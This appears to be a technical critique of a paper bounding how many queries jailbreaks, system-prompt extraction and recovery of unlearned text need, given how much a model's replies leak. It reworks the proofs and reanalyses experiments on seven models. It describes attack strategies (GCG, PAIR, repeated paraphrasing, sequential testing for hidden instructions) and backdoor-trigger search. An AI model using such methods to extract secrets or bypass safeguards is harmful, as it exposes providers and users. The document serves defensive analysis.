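*Information theory and coding* (Sutera, 2019) uses a similar game, in which a player looks for a submarine hidden in one square of an eight-by-eight grid. A hit on the first shot provides 6 bits of information, and a miss provides 0.0227. Misses become more informative as squares run out, and a player who misses until only one square is left also gets 6 bits in total. Similarly, a search for the working prompt provides 10 bits in total, whether it takes one query or a thousand. Testing prompts one at a time is slow because most tests provide very little information.

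"Which half?" is also a yes-or-no question, so the number of possible replies isn't what makes single tests slow. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved a limit that helps to explain this. They studied attackers who try to fool a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories. The unknown is the classifier's whole decision boundary, which corresponds to the whole pattern of answers and refusals in a language model. Let $s$ be the probability of success for the best plan that an attacker could fix without any queries. After $q$ yes-or-no replies,

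$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le 2^q s$$

because there are only $2^q$ possible sequences of replies, and the attacker can prepare at most one plan for each. With 1,024 candidates, $s = 1/1024$, so the attacker needs at least ten yes-or-no replies to be certain of success. Halving the candidates achieves this. With single tests, the replies are nearly always ten refusals in a row, and the chance of having found the prompt is still below 1%.

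Głuch and Urbanke count an attack as successful only if it causes at least half of the errors that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause, so one lucky hit isn't enough. Similarly, someone trying to jailbreak a model can get a single answer by luck, but has to learn much more of the pattern to find a method that works for many different requests.

Some chatbot replies contain hints about which candidates an attacker should try next, though these are weaker than learning which half of the candidates to keep. If token probabilities show that the model came much closer to answering one refused prompt than another, the attacker can concentrate on variations of that prompt. This speeds up the search only if prompts that nearly work tend to resemble prompts that do.

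### How far a common unit goes

Kaneko and Baldwin's framing is strongest when T is a fixed pattern or, as in the example, the identity of the working prompt. A provider can then compare different disclosures, such as token probabilities, reasoning traces and labels on refusals, by how many bits each reveals about the same T. MBZUAI describes this as a budget. If a provider reveals at most $I$ bits per query and allows $N$ queries an hour, no attacker can learn more than $N \times I$ bits an hour. If no reply to the attacker with 1,024 candidates carried more than half a bit, no method could be certain of identifying the working prompt in fewer than 20 queries. Other researchers have begun to measure disclosures in bits, and *Spore* (2026) applies the bound to attacks that extract private data.

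Measuring information in bits doesn't mean that every bit is equally useful, though. It is also hard to say how many bits the pattern contains for a real model, because nobody can list every possible prompt.

Even when T is the same and replies carry the same number of bits, the number of queries can differ greatly. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) proves this for backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, and a trigger is a change to the input that sets it off. The searcher is a defender who knows the classifier is one of 48 possibilities and wants a trigger that works on it.

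Hwang and Seok constructed two families of 48 classifiers. The same triggers work in both families, and the reply to any given first query carries the same number of bits in both. In the "fast" family, different queries reveal different binary digits of a number that identifies the classifier. In the "slow" family, the queries largely repeat one another, so in the worst case each reply rules out only one more classifier. They also considered a defender who learns only whether a trigger worked, and a variant in which two triggers work on each classifier instead of one. The table gives the number of queries needed to be sure of finding a working trigger.

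| What the defender sees | One working trigger | Two working triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the trigger worked | 47 | 23 |
| The predicted category, slow family | 15 | 8 |
| The predicted category, fast family | 5 | 4 |

Having two working triggers shortens the search because the defender can stop once a single trigger works on every remaining classifier. Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers that reproduced the one-trigger column exactly. The results show that a provider can't work out the number of queries from the bits in a typical first reply without knowing how much later replies would repeat it. Hwang and Seok designed both families to make this point, so the results don't measure how often language models' replies overlap in this way.

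## How many queries must an attacker make?

Kaneko and Baldwin argue that an attacker who accepts a probability of error $\varepsilon$ must send at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, where $I$ is the number of bits leaked per query. This is not a true minimum. When T is a yes-or-no fact, a well-known statistical test can manage with about a quarter as many queries. When T is a hidden text, the formula leaves out the length of the text, which usually matters more than anything else. It does correctly describe how the cost grows with accuracy when T is a yes-or-no fact and each reply is weak evidence.

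All of this concerns a T that stays the same from query to query.

### The claimed minimum

Consider again the user who thinks it equally likely that a chatbot does or doesn't have an instruction to avoid privacy complaints. Each reply gives a verdict that is right 60% of the time, and so carries 0.029 bits. If the user wants to be wrong at most 1% of the time, the formula gives

$$\frac{\log_2 100}{0.02905} = \frac{6.64}{0.02905} \approx 229 \text{ queries}$$

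Doubling the leak would halve this number. Reducing the tolerated error tenfold, to 0.1%, would add 114 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin also state the result for adaptive attackers, using the largest number of bits that any single query could reveal, $I_{\max}$. MBZUAI presents the formula as a limit on "any attacker", so one attacker who reliably succeeds with fewer queries than the formula requires would refute it.

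### The proof

The proof begins with Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty can remain after a guess with a given error rate. Suppose T is yes or no, and the attacker's guess is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. Anyone who knew the guess and whether it was wrong would know T. The uncertainty about T that remains after the guess is therefore no greater than the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which is at most $h(\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.081 bits. The attacker began with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the replies together must have supplied at least $1 - 0.081 = 0.919$ bits.

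Next comes the chain rule, according to which the information in a series of replies is the sum of what each reply adds to the earlier ones:

$$I(Z_1, \dots, Z_N; T) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} I(Z_n; T \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_{n-1})$$

If no reply adds more than $I$ bits, then $N$ replies add at most $N \times I$. Putting the two steps together gives

$$N \ge \frac{1 - h(\varepsilon)}{I}$$

or $0.919 / 0.02905 \approx 31.6$, so at least 32 queries.

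Kaneko and Baldwin take the same two steps and reach $N I \ge H(T) - h(\varepsilon)$. They then observe, correctly, that $h(\varepsilon)$ is smaller than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, and conclude that $N I \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This doesn't follow. The inequality subtracts $h(\varepsilon)$ from $H(T)$, so putting the larger quantity in its place gives only

$$N I \ge H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

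For a fair-coin T and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $1 - 6.64 = -5.64$. Since $N I$ is never negative, the inequality holds for every $N$ and rules nothing out.

The conclusion is false as well as unproved. If every reply reveals T exactly, then $I = 1$ and the formula gives 6.64 queries, though one is enough. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) note in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that when no observation could arise under both possibilities, one observation is enough to distinguish them at any level of accuracy. The formula also fails for an attacker who accepts being wrong half the time. That attacker can toss a coin and send no queries, but the formula still gives 35 queries for the 60% verdict.

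A yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit, so the replies can't supply more than one bit about T in total, however accurate the attacker wants to be. An argument that only adds up bits therefore can't show that the attacker needs 6.64 bits.

### Wald's sequential test

Kaneko and Baldwin use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to show that attackers can reach the minimum number of queries. The test keeps a running tally of the evidence and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, describe it as the optimal procedure when there are two possibilities and only one kind of observation to make.

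The user starts with even odds on whether the instruction exists. A verdict that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ if it is for the instruction, and divides them by 1.5 if it is against. After two verdicts for the instruction, the odds are 2.25 to 1. A verdict against it then brings them back to 1.5 to 1. Opposite verdicts cancel, so the user only has to track the difference between the number of verdicts for and against.

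To be wrong at most 1% of the time, the user needs odds of at least 99 to 1. A lead of 11 verdicts gives about 86 to 1, and a lead of 12 gives about 130 to 1. The user therefore keeps asking until one answer leads by 12, then accepts it, and is wrong with probability $1/(1 + 1.5^{12})$, or 0.76%.

The average number of queries follows from how fast the lead grows. Each query moves the tally towards the truth by one step with probability 0.6 and away from it by one step with probability 0.4, an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth. When the user stops, the true side is 12 ahead in 99.24% of cases and 12 behind in the rest, which averages 11.82. According to a theorem of Wald's, the average final lead equals the average number of queries times the average step, so

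$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{11.82}{0.2} \approx 59 \text{ queries}$$

The same strategy that Kaneko and Baldwin chose to show that their minimum is attainable thus beats it by a wide margin.

A simpler method is to fix the number of queries in advance and take the majority verdict. This requires 133 queries to keep the error at or below 1%. The sequential test uses fewer queries on average because it stops early when the first verdicts agree, though some runs can take more than 133.

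The table repeats these calculations for more reliable verdicts, again with equal starting odds and a tolerated error of 1%. All numbers except the averages are rounded up to whole queries.

| How often each verdict is right | Published formula | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Sequential test, average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 229 | 32 | 59 | 133 |
| 75% | 36 | 5 | 9.9 | 19 |
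| 90% | 13 | 2 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 100% | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, both strategies need fewer queries than the published minimum. Fano's inequality gives a valid lower bound, but that bound is well below the number of queries the attacker needs when the verdicts are unreliable.

### A minimum that does grow with accuracy

The minimum from Fano's inequality is also weak when $\varepsilon$ is small. It never exceeds $1/0.02905$, or about 34 queries for the 60% verdict, but the sequential test needs more and more queries as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. To explain this growth, we have to measure the strength of evidence rather than the reduction in uncertainty.

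Let $p_1$ be the probabilities of the possible replies if the instruction exists, and $p_0$ the probabilities if it doesn't. A reply $z$ multiplies the odds by $p_1(z)/p_0(z)$. The average logarithm of this factor when the instruction exists is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_z p_1(z) \log_2 \frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

For the 60% verdict, $D = 0.2 \times \log_2 1.5 \approx 0.117$, and it is the same if the instruction doesn't exist.

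Now consider the user's final decision as a piece of evidence. If it is right 99% of the time whichever way the truth lies, anyone who hears it can multiply their odds by 99 in the direction it points. Its average strength is $(0.99 - 0.01) \times \log_2 99 \approx 6.50$. A decision based on the replies can't be stronger evidence, on average, than the replies themselves. $N$ replies have an average strength of $N \times D$, so

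$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge \frac{(1 - 2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{D}$$

For the 60% verdict this gives $6.50/0.117 \approx 55.5$ queries. The sequential test needs slightly more, 59, because the odds jump from 86:1 to 130:1, so the user can't stop at exactly 99:1.

This minimum also covers attackers who change their questions, if $D$ is the largest value over all available questions and both directions. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the numerator is close to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is the numerator Kaneko and Baldwin wanted, but their denominator was wrong.

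When each reply is only weak evidence, the two denominators are closely related. If every possible reply is nearly as likely under $p_1$ as under $p_0$, then $D$ is about four times $I$. For the 60% verdict, the ratio is $0.117/0.029$, or 4.03. The real minimum is therefore about

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{4I}$$

which here is 57 queries. In practice, each tenfold reduction in the tolerated error costs the user about 28 more queries, rather than 114. The published formula has the right shape and is too high by a factor of about four.

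Pensia and colleagues give a similar result for attackers who fix the number of queries in advance. When the two possibilities start out equally likely and each observation is weak, the number of queries needed is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ divided by the Hellinger divergence, another measure of how far apart $p_1$ and $p_0$ are. This divergence is within a constant factor of $I$ when the starting odds are even. The published formula therefore scales correctly in this setting too, but it doesn't give the exact minimum.

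The scaling can disappear if the attacker may stop at any time and some replies are conclusive. One example is the chatbot mentioned earlier that settles the question beyond doubt in 2.9% of replies, and so leaks as much per reply as the 60% verdict. Here it does so whichever answer is true. A user who waits for a conclusive reply needs about 34 queries on average and is never wrong. This average stays the same however small an error the user will accept, whereas the published formula gives 229 queries for an error of 1% and 687 for an error of one in a million.

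An attacker can therefore need an average of 34 queries against one chatbot and 59 against another to reach the same accuracy, even though both leak the same number of bits per query. So no formula that uses only $\varepsilon$ and $I$ can give the exact number of queries. The minimum from Fano's inequality is nearly the best lower bound such a formula could give, because the number for the chatbot with occasional conclusive replies is almost that low.

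### What survives of the second theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem states that, for a yes-or-no T with even starting odds, the sequential test needs on average no more than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries, plus a constant. This is true under ordinary conditions, although the proof contains an error. It equates $I$ with half the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction:

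$$I(Z;T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) + D(p_0 \,\|\, p_1)\right] \quad \text{(incorrect)}$$

For the 60% verdict, the right-hand side is 0.117 and the mutual information is 0.029. If the replies reveal T, the equation fails because the divergences are infinite while $I$ is 1 bit. The appendix makes much the same substitution by defining mutual information as the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

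The mutual information compares each set of probabilities with their average, $m = (p_1 + p_0)/2$:

$$I(Z;T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p_1 \,\|\, m) + D(p_0 \,\|\, m)\right]$$

This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is smaller because $m$ lies between $p_1$ and $p_0$, so $m$ is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

The mistake turns out to be harmless for this theorem. Replacing $m$ with any other set of probabilities can only increase the right-hand side. If we replace it with $p_0$, the second term becomes zero and we get

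$$I(Z;T) \le \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)$$

and replacing it with $p_1$ gives the same inequality for the other direction. The sequential test takes roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/D$ queries, and $D$ is at least $2I$, so the average is at most about half of what the theorem allows. For the 60% verdict, half would be about 114 queries, and the actual average is 59.

The added constant accounts for the tally overshooting the stopping point. It doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but it depends on the model. For the 60% verdict, it is only a few queries.

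Once corrected, the second theorem clearly conflicts with the first. If the sequential test always needs at most about half of $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries for small $\varepsilon$, then $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ can't be a minimum for a yes-or-no T, whatever kind of reply the model gives.

### Questions and beliefs that change

The proof of the first theorem has another problem when attackers are adaptive. Kaneko and Baldwin define $I_{\max}$ as the most that any query could reveal to an attacker who still has their starting beliefs, but the chain rule needs a limit on what each query reveals after all the earlier replies. A query that would reveal very little if asked first may reveal a great deal to an attacker who has already learned from other replies.

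Suppose an operator has hidden a 16-bit code, and exactly one of 16 phrasings makes the model output it. Suppose also that the model's answer to the right question identifies the phrasing that works. The attacker wants to know both the phrasing (4 bits) and the code (16 bits), so T contains 20 bits.

At the start, asking which phrasing works reveals 4 bits. Trying a phrasing at random works only one time in sixteen, and reveals

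$$h\left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right) + \tfrac{1}{16} \times 16 \approx 1.34 \text{ bits}$$

on average. The largest leak from any first query is therefore 4 bits, and a proof that applied this limit throughout would conclude that the attacker needs at least five queries. Two are enough. The attacker asks which phrasing works and then uses it, and the second reply reveals 16 bits, four times the supposed maximum.

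To cover adaptive attackers, the limit must be the largest leak for any question and any state of belief about T, which is Shannon's channel capacity. In the example the capacity is just over 16 bits, so the attacker needs at least two queries, which is correct. For the 60% verdict the capacity is 0.029 bits, the leak when the odds are even, because that is when the question is most informative.

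This problem doesn't arise when an attacker repeats the same question. The replies are then independent given T, and the information they give about T overlaps, so later replies can't add more on average than the first.

The number of queries needed for a given level of accuracy also depends on the attacker's starting beliefs, as an example from Pensia and colleagues shows. Suppose a chatbot with a certain instruction mentions it in 1% of its replies, and a chatbot without the instruction never does. An attacker who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the instruction exists can guess that it doesn't, without sending any queries, and be wrong with probability 0.001. To reduce this to 0.0001, the attacker must send enough queries to have a 90% chance of seeing the instruction mentioned if it exists, which takes 230 queries.

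An attacker who is 99.9% sure that the instruction exists, and who also tolerates a 0.0001 probability of being wrong, needs 917 queries. Overturning such a strong belief takes many responses that show no sign of the instruction. This is four times as many queries as in the previous case, although the chatbot and the tolerated error are the same.

### The length of a hidden text

Hidden instructions and forgotten texts have far more than two possible values. For these, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a valid lower bound on the number of queries, but then drop its most important part when they simplify it.

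Suppose T is one of $K$ equally likely texts. If the attacker's guess is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the remaining uncertainty has two parts. One is whether the guess is wrong, which is at most 1 bit. The other is which of the remaining texts is the right one if the guess is wrong. This is at most $\log_2 K$ bits and arises with probability $\varepsilon$. The replies must have supplied everything else, so

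$$N \ge \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

For adaptive attackers, $I$ must again be the channel capacity.

If a secret is nine random digits, $\log_2 K$ is 29.9 bits. If each reply reveals at most one bit, an attacker who wants to recover all nine digits with a 1% chance of error needs at least $0.99 \times 29.9 - 1 = 28.6$ queries, which rounds up to 29.

Kaneko and Baldwin point out that the numerator is larger than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ if $K$ is large enough, and so return to $N \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$. With a tolerated error of 1%, this step is valid for secrets of about 8 bits or more, but it lowers the bound from 29 queries to 7. An attacker with seven yes-or-no replies has at most a 128 in a billion chance of naming the right code, by Głuch and Urbanke's counting argument.

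The gap grows with the length of the secret. The table assumes an error of 1% and, based on Shannon's estimate, that a 300-character English text is one of $2^{700}$ equally likely texts.

| Secret | Bits | Simplified formula, 1 bit per query | Sound minimum, 1 bit per query | Sound minimum, 50 bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random digits | 13.3 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| Nine random digits | 29.9 | 7 | 29 | 1 |
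| 300 characters of English | 700 | 7 | 692 | 14 |
| 300 random letters and spaces | 1,426 | 7 | 1,412 | 29 |

An attacker who accepts an approximate copy needs fewer bits, but the length still matters much more than the tolerated error. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% raises the sound minimum for the English text from 692 queries to 699.

Kaneko and Baldwin nevertheless conclude that $\log(1/\varepsilon)/I$ gives the right order of magnitude for every kind of target. Their upper limit for texts, in the appendix, includes a term for length, but this term doesn't increase as the leak becomes smaller. It should, because an attacker needs twice as many queries to collect the same number of bits when each reply carries half as many.

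*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, by Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), deals with secrets in company documents and puts the length first. If $H(S)$ is the entropy of the secret and no reply adds more than $\ell$ bits to what the earlier replies revealed, then removing all uncertainty takes at least

$$N \ge \frac{H(S)}{\ell}$$

queries. For a nine-digit project code and yes-or-no replies, this is 30 queries, one more than the minimum for an attacker who accepts an error of 1%. There is no $\varepsilon$ in this inequality because it concerns complete recovery. It is also sound for adaptive attackers, since Balashov and colleagues apply their limit to each reply in the light of the earlier ones.

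If only one token in a reply depends on the secret, the reply can reveal at most $\log_2$ of the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, this is 16.6 bits. Two such tokens could hold the nine-digit code, and 43 could hold the 700 bits of the English text. One query can therefore be enough to extract a system prompt, which fits the finding that most applications reveal their instructions. Long secrets take many queries only if something keeps the model from repeating them.

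### Finding and confirming

Length and accuracy both have a cost, and an older result from communication theory shows how they combine. As Naghshvar and Javidi recount, the mathematician Marat Burnashev studied how many times someone must use a noisy line to send one of $K$ messages when the receiver can report back after each use. For long messages and small errors, the average is about

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \approx \frac{\log_2 K}{C} + \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{D}$$

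where $C$ is the channel capacity and $D$ is the largest divergence between any two sets of reply probabilities. The first term is the cost of finding a likely candidate, and the second is the cost of confirming it.

Suppose the attacker can ask any yes-or-no question about the nine-digit code, and each answer is right 60% of the time. Finding the code then takes about $29.9/0.02905 \approx 1{,}029$ queries, and confirming it to within a 1% error takes about 57 more. The published formula gives 229 for the whole task.

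Burnashev also devised a two-phase strategy that approaches this limit. The sender first conveys as much information as possible, then uses the remaining transmissions to check whether the receiver has the right message. Naghshvar and Javidi extended the approach to searches in which the investigator chooses what to inspect. They proved that a strategy of this kind is close to the best possible when an inspection's reliability doesn't depend on how many places it covers. For other kinds of noise, the best achievable speed is still largely unknown. A language model's replies may well have noise of these other kinds, because a model may answer a vague question about a secret more or less reliably than a precise one.

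Research on extracting secrets has not always accounted for the secret's length. *Spore* applies the published formula unchanged to private data several tokens long, with a reference rate of 1.5 bits per query. At this rate, the formula gives 5 queries for a 1% error on any secret, but recovering nine random digits would take at least 20. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) did vary the length in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. Their best rate of complete recovery from Claude Opus 4.6's replies to harmless requests fell from 100% for two digits to 82% for four.

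### When T is a number

Kaneko and Baldwin apply the same formula to a T that can take any value in a range, such as the share of female patients in a training set. The attacker wants an estimate within a distance $\delta$ of the truth, and accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of missing by more. The inequality they start from gives a total of

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\log_2\frac{\text{range}}{\delta} - \log_2 e \text{ bits}$$

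If the range and $\delta$ stay fixed, this approaches a constant as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the paper says that $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ becomes the dominant term. The appendix makes $\delta$ proportional to $\varepsilon$, which does bring in the logarithm, but $\varepsilon$ then stands for both how precise the estimate must be and how often it may fail.

Even with this definition, the attacker can't generally reach the claimed number of queries. Suppose a model's outputs mirror its training data exactly, and the attacker starts with no idea of the share. One labelled output then gives about 0.28 bits on average. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 24 queries, plus a constant that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. But to get within one percentage point of the true share 99% of the time, the attacker needs about 16,600 outputs if the share is close to one half. Halving the error takes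 four times as many outputs, so the number needed grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Multiplying the information in the first output by the number of outputs overstates the total, because later outputs mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

### "From quadratic to logarithmic"

The abstract of Kaneko and Baldwin's paper also makes the more dramatic claim that even a modest increase in disclosure reduces the number of queries an attack needs "from quadratic to logarithmic" in the desired accuracy. The introduction calls this a "square-versus-log phase transition". But for a model that leaks almost nothing, both the introduction and MBZUAI's account give about $1/\varepsilon$ queries, which is linear in $1/\varepsilon$, not quadratic.

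Neither version follows from the theorems. If the replies carry no information about T, no number of queries can improve on the attacker's first guess. As $I$ approaches zero, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ grows without limit, but for any fixed $I$ above zero it remains logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$. A larger leak proportionally reduces the number of queries needed.

The claim could also be about an attacker who learns nothing from the replies and just keeps trying until a jailbreak works. Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability of having failed every time. If each try succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, then all $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-s)^N$, and the attacker needs

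$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-s)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{s}$$

tries. With a 1% chance of success on each try, the attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success after 459 tries, and a 99.99% chance after 917. Reducing the probability of failure a hundredfold doubles the number of tries. If the cost were proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, it would multiply the number by 100, and if the cost were quadratic, by 10,000. Blind repetition is therefore already logarithmic, and the attacker has gained nothing from token probabilities or reasoning traces. Better information can still help a great deal by raising $s$, since an attacker whose tries succeed 10% of the time needs only 44 of them for a 99% chance.

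A cost of $1/\varepsilon$ can arise when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the chance of success per try varies from request to request, with every value between 0 and 1 equally common. The share of requests still unanswered after $N$ tries each is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-s)^N \, ds = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

so getting all but 1% of them answered takes 99 tries per request, and getting all but 0.01% answered takes 9,999. The cause is a small group of very difficult requests, for which repetition is slow. Kaneko and Baldwin make no such assumption about how difficulty varies.

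The theorems seem to have no published corrections or replies, and Kaneko and Baldwin's abstract on the conference website still contains the claim about a quadratic number of queries.

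## Do attacks on real models follow the predicted relation?

Attacks on real models followed the predicted relation in the only experiments that test it. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models and found that, when the attacker adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. But the same pattern could arise if some settings made attacks succeed more often without the attacker learning anything. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on newer models.

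### The experiments

The seven models were gpt-4o-mini (labeled "GPT-4" in the results), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2, and the Maverick and Scout versions of Llama 4. Their developers released them between July 2024 and April 2025, and none of them is a current model.

In three separate tasks, the attacker tried to extract a system prompt, get the model to answer harmful requests from AdvBench (a widely used collection), and recover the unlearned Wikibooks pages. Kaneko and Baldwin ran all three on the OLMo and Llama models, but only the second, the jailbreak task, on gpt-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

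For system prompts and Wikibooks pages, an attack succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much wording two texts share in the same order. A jailbreak succeeded if OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, flagged the reply for any category of harmful content. A flagged reply may not have answered the request.

The attacker saw the answer text, either alone or with token probabilities, a reasoning trace, or both. One attack method was non-adaptive and paraphrased a starting prompt until one of the paraphrases worked. The other two, GCG and PAIR, were adaptive. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

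DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace by default, but the OLMo models and gpt-4o-mini wrote one because the prompt told them to think step by step. Kaneko and Baldwin don't say whether the prompted models also reasoned step by step when the attacker couldn't see the trace. If they didn't, the comparison changed both how the models behaved and how much the attacker saw.

### Query counts and slopes

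According to the abstract, attacks took about a thousand queries with answer text alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with reasoning traces. MBZUAI gives thousands, hundreds and dozens. The effect is smaller in the results section, where revealing both extra signals cuts queries by roughly a factor of ten. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in all these accounts attacks take fewer queries when the model reveals more.

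To test the formula, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries $N$ against the logarithm of the estimated leak $I$, and fitted a straight line. If $N$ is proportional to $1/I$, the line has a slope of −1. The table gives the average slope for each model. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least as far from −1 as the one observed, if the true slope were −1. For models tested on several tasks, the table gives the smallest p-value.

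| Model | Adaptive slope | p-value | Non-adaptive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| gpt-4o-mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

Kaneko and Baldwin write that every adaptive slope is statistically indistinguishable from −1, with a p-value above 0.05, but the p-value for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039. This exception is weak evidence against the formula, since DeepSeek-R1's slope of −1.03 is very close to −1. There are also 17 tests (three tasks for each of five models and one task for each of two others), and at least one of 17 independent tests would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance 58% of the time.

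The OLMo results are odder, because they fit the prediction too well. For the 7B model, the smallest of three p-values is 0.978. If the true slope were −1 and the tests were independent, all three p-values would be this high about once in 100,000 times. Even if the three tests amounted to a single test, this would happen only about 2% of the time. The table's caption may describe the p-values wrongly, or the tests may not suit the data.

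A high p-value also doesn't establish that a slope is exactly −1. The average slope for OLMo 2 13B is −1.03, so the slope for at least one task must have differed from −1 by about 0.03 or more. Since no p-value was below 0.854, the standard error for that task must have been about 0.14 or more, so the data are also compatible with a slope of −1.2. The slopes for gpt-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 seem much more precise, with standard errors of about 0.02 or less if each slope comes from the jailbreak task alone.

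The slopes for non-adaptive attacks are far from −1. Kaneko and Baldwin say this is because a fixed series of paraphrases can't use what the replies reveal. The limit of 2,000 queries may also have flattened the slopes, because $N$ can't exceed it however little the model leaks. Kaneko and Baldwin don't explain how they counted attacks that never succeeded.

### What a slope of −1 can establish

Any relation of the form $N = c/I$ has a slope of −1, whatever the constant $c$. The published formula sets $c$ to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This is about four times too high for a yes-or-no T with weak evidence, and it leaves out the length of a hidden text. The experiments can't detect either error because they test only the dependence on $I$, not on $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. To test both, Kaneko and Baldwin would have had to vary the tolerated error $\varepsilon$, but they don't state which value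 they used.

They also report that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the formula's minimum. Wald's sequential test does need fewer, so the result may mean only that GCG and PAIR are much less efficient than the best possible attack.

### How the leak was estimated

Calculating mutual information exactly requires the probability of every possible reply, which is infeasible for long texts. Kaneko and Baldwin instead trained a "critic", a neural network that assigns a score $f(z,t)$ to a reply $z$ paired with a success label $t$. The critic is given both real pairs and shuffled pairs, in which the label belongs to a different reply. If it learns to distinguish them, the replies must contain information about the labels.

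Three methods turn the critic's scores into an estimate. The one called MINE uses the inequality

$$I(Z;T) \ge \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{f}\right]\right)$$

where the factor in front converts the result to bits. A critic that gives every pair a score of zero yields an estimate of zero, and a better critic yields a higher one. The second method, NWJ, replaces the logarithm with a simpler expression. The third, InfoNCE, measures how well the critic picks out the real partner from a batch of alternatives. The critic in all three was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with a few extra layers that Kaneko and Baldwin trained for the purpose. They used the highest of the three estimates each time.

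With unlimited data, all three methods can only underestimate the leak, so the highest estimate is the most accurate. Kaneko and Baldwin call using the highest estimate conservative, but it isn't conservative for a provider, who would conclude that the model leaks less than it does. With limited data, the estimates can also be too high, and taking the highest of the three favours any that are. MBZUAI acknowledges that the estimates are approximations. In *Information Leakage Detection Through Approximate Bayes-Optimal Prediction*, Hüllermeier lists several weaknesses of using such estimates to detect leaks, including poor performance on data with many dimensions, trouble converging, and misestimation.

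These errors matter most when the leak is small. An error of 0.01 bits changes a leak of 0.5 bits by 2%, but it doubles a leak of 0.01 bits, which moves the point far on a logarithmic scale. Small leaks are also the hardest to estimate. If one query in a thousand succeeds, a sample of 1,000 replies contains about one success for the critic to learn from.

RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time, and Kaneko and Baldwin don't say how they handled longer traces. If the critic missed more of the information in some disclosure settings than in others, the slope would change.

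### Higher success rates could produce a similar slope

Kaneko and Baldwin compute the success flag from the reply, so the mutual information is the flag's entropy, $I = h(p)$, where $p$ is the share of queries that succeed. An attacker who keeps trying with the same chance of success each time needs $1/p$ queries on average. The mutual information and the average number of queries therefore both depend only on $p$.

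| Success rate per query, $p$ | Average queries, $1/p$ | Bits per query, $h(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.081 |
| 3% | 33 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.469 |

Going from the first row to the second gives a slope of

$$\frac{\log_{10} 100 - \log_{10} 1000}{\log_{10} 0.0808 - \log_{10} 0.0114} \approx -1.18$$

and going from the first row to the third gives −1.20. The first three rows have about the same numbers of queries as the abstract reports for answer text, token probabilities and reasoning traces. Yet the attacker in this calculation learns nothing from one query to the next. Anything that makes the model comply more often, such as an instruction to think step by step, would raise $I$ and reduce $N$ together.

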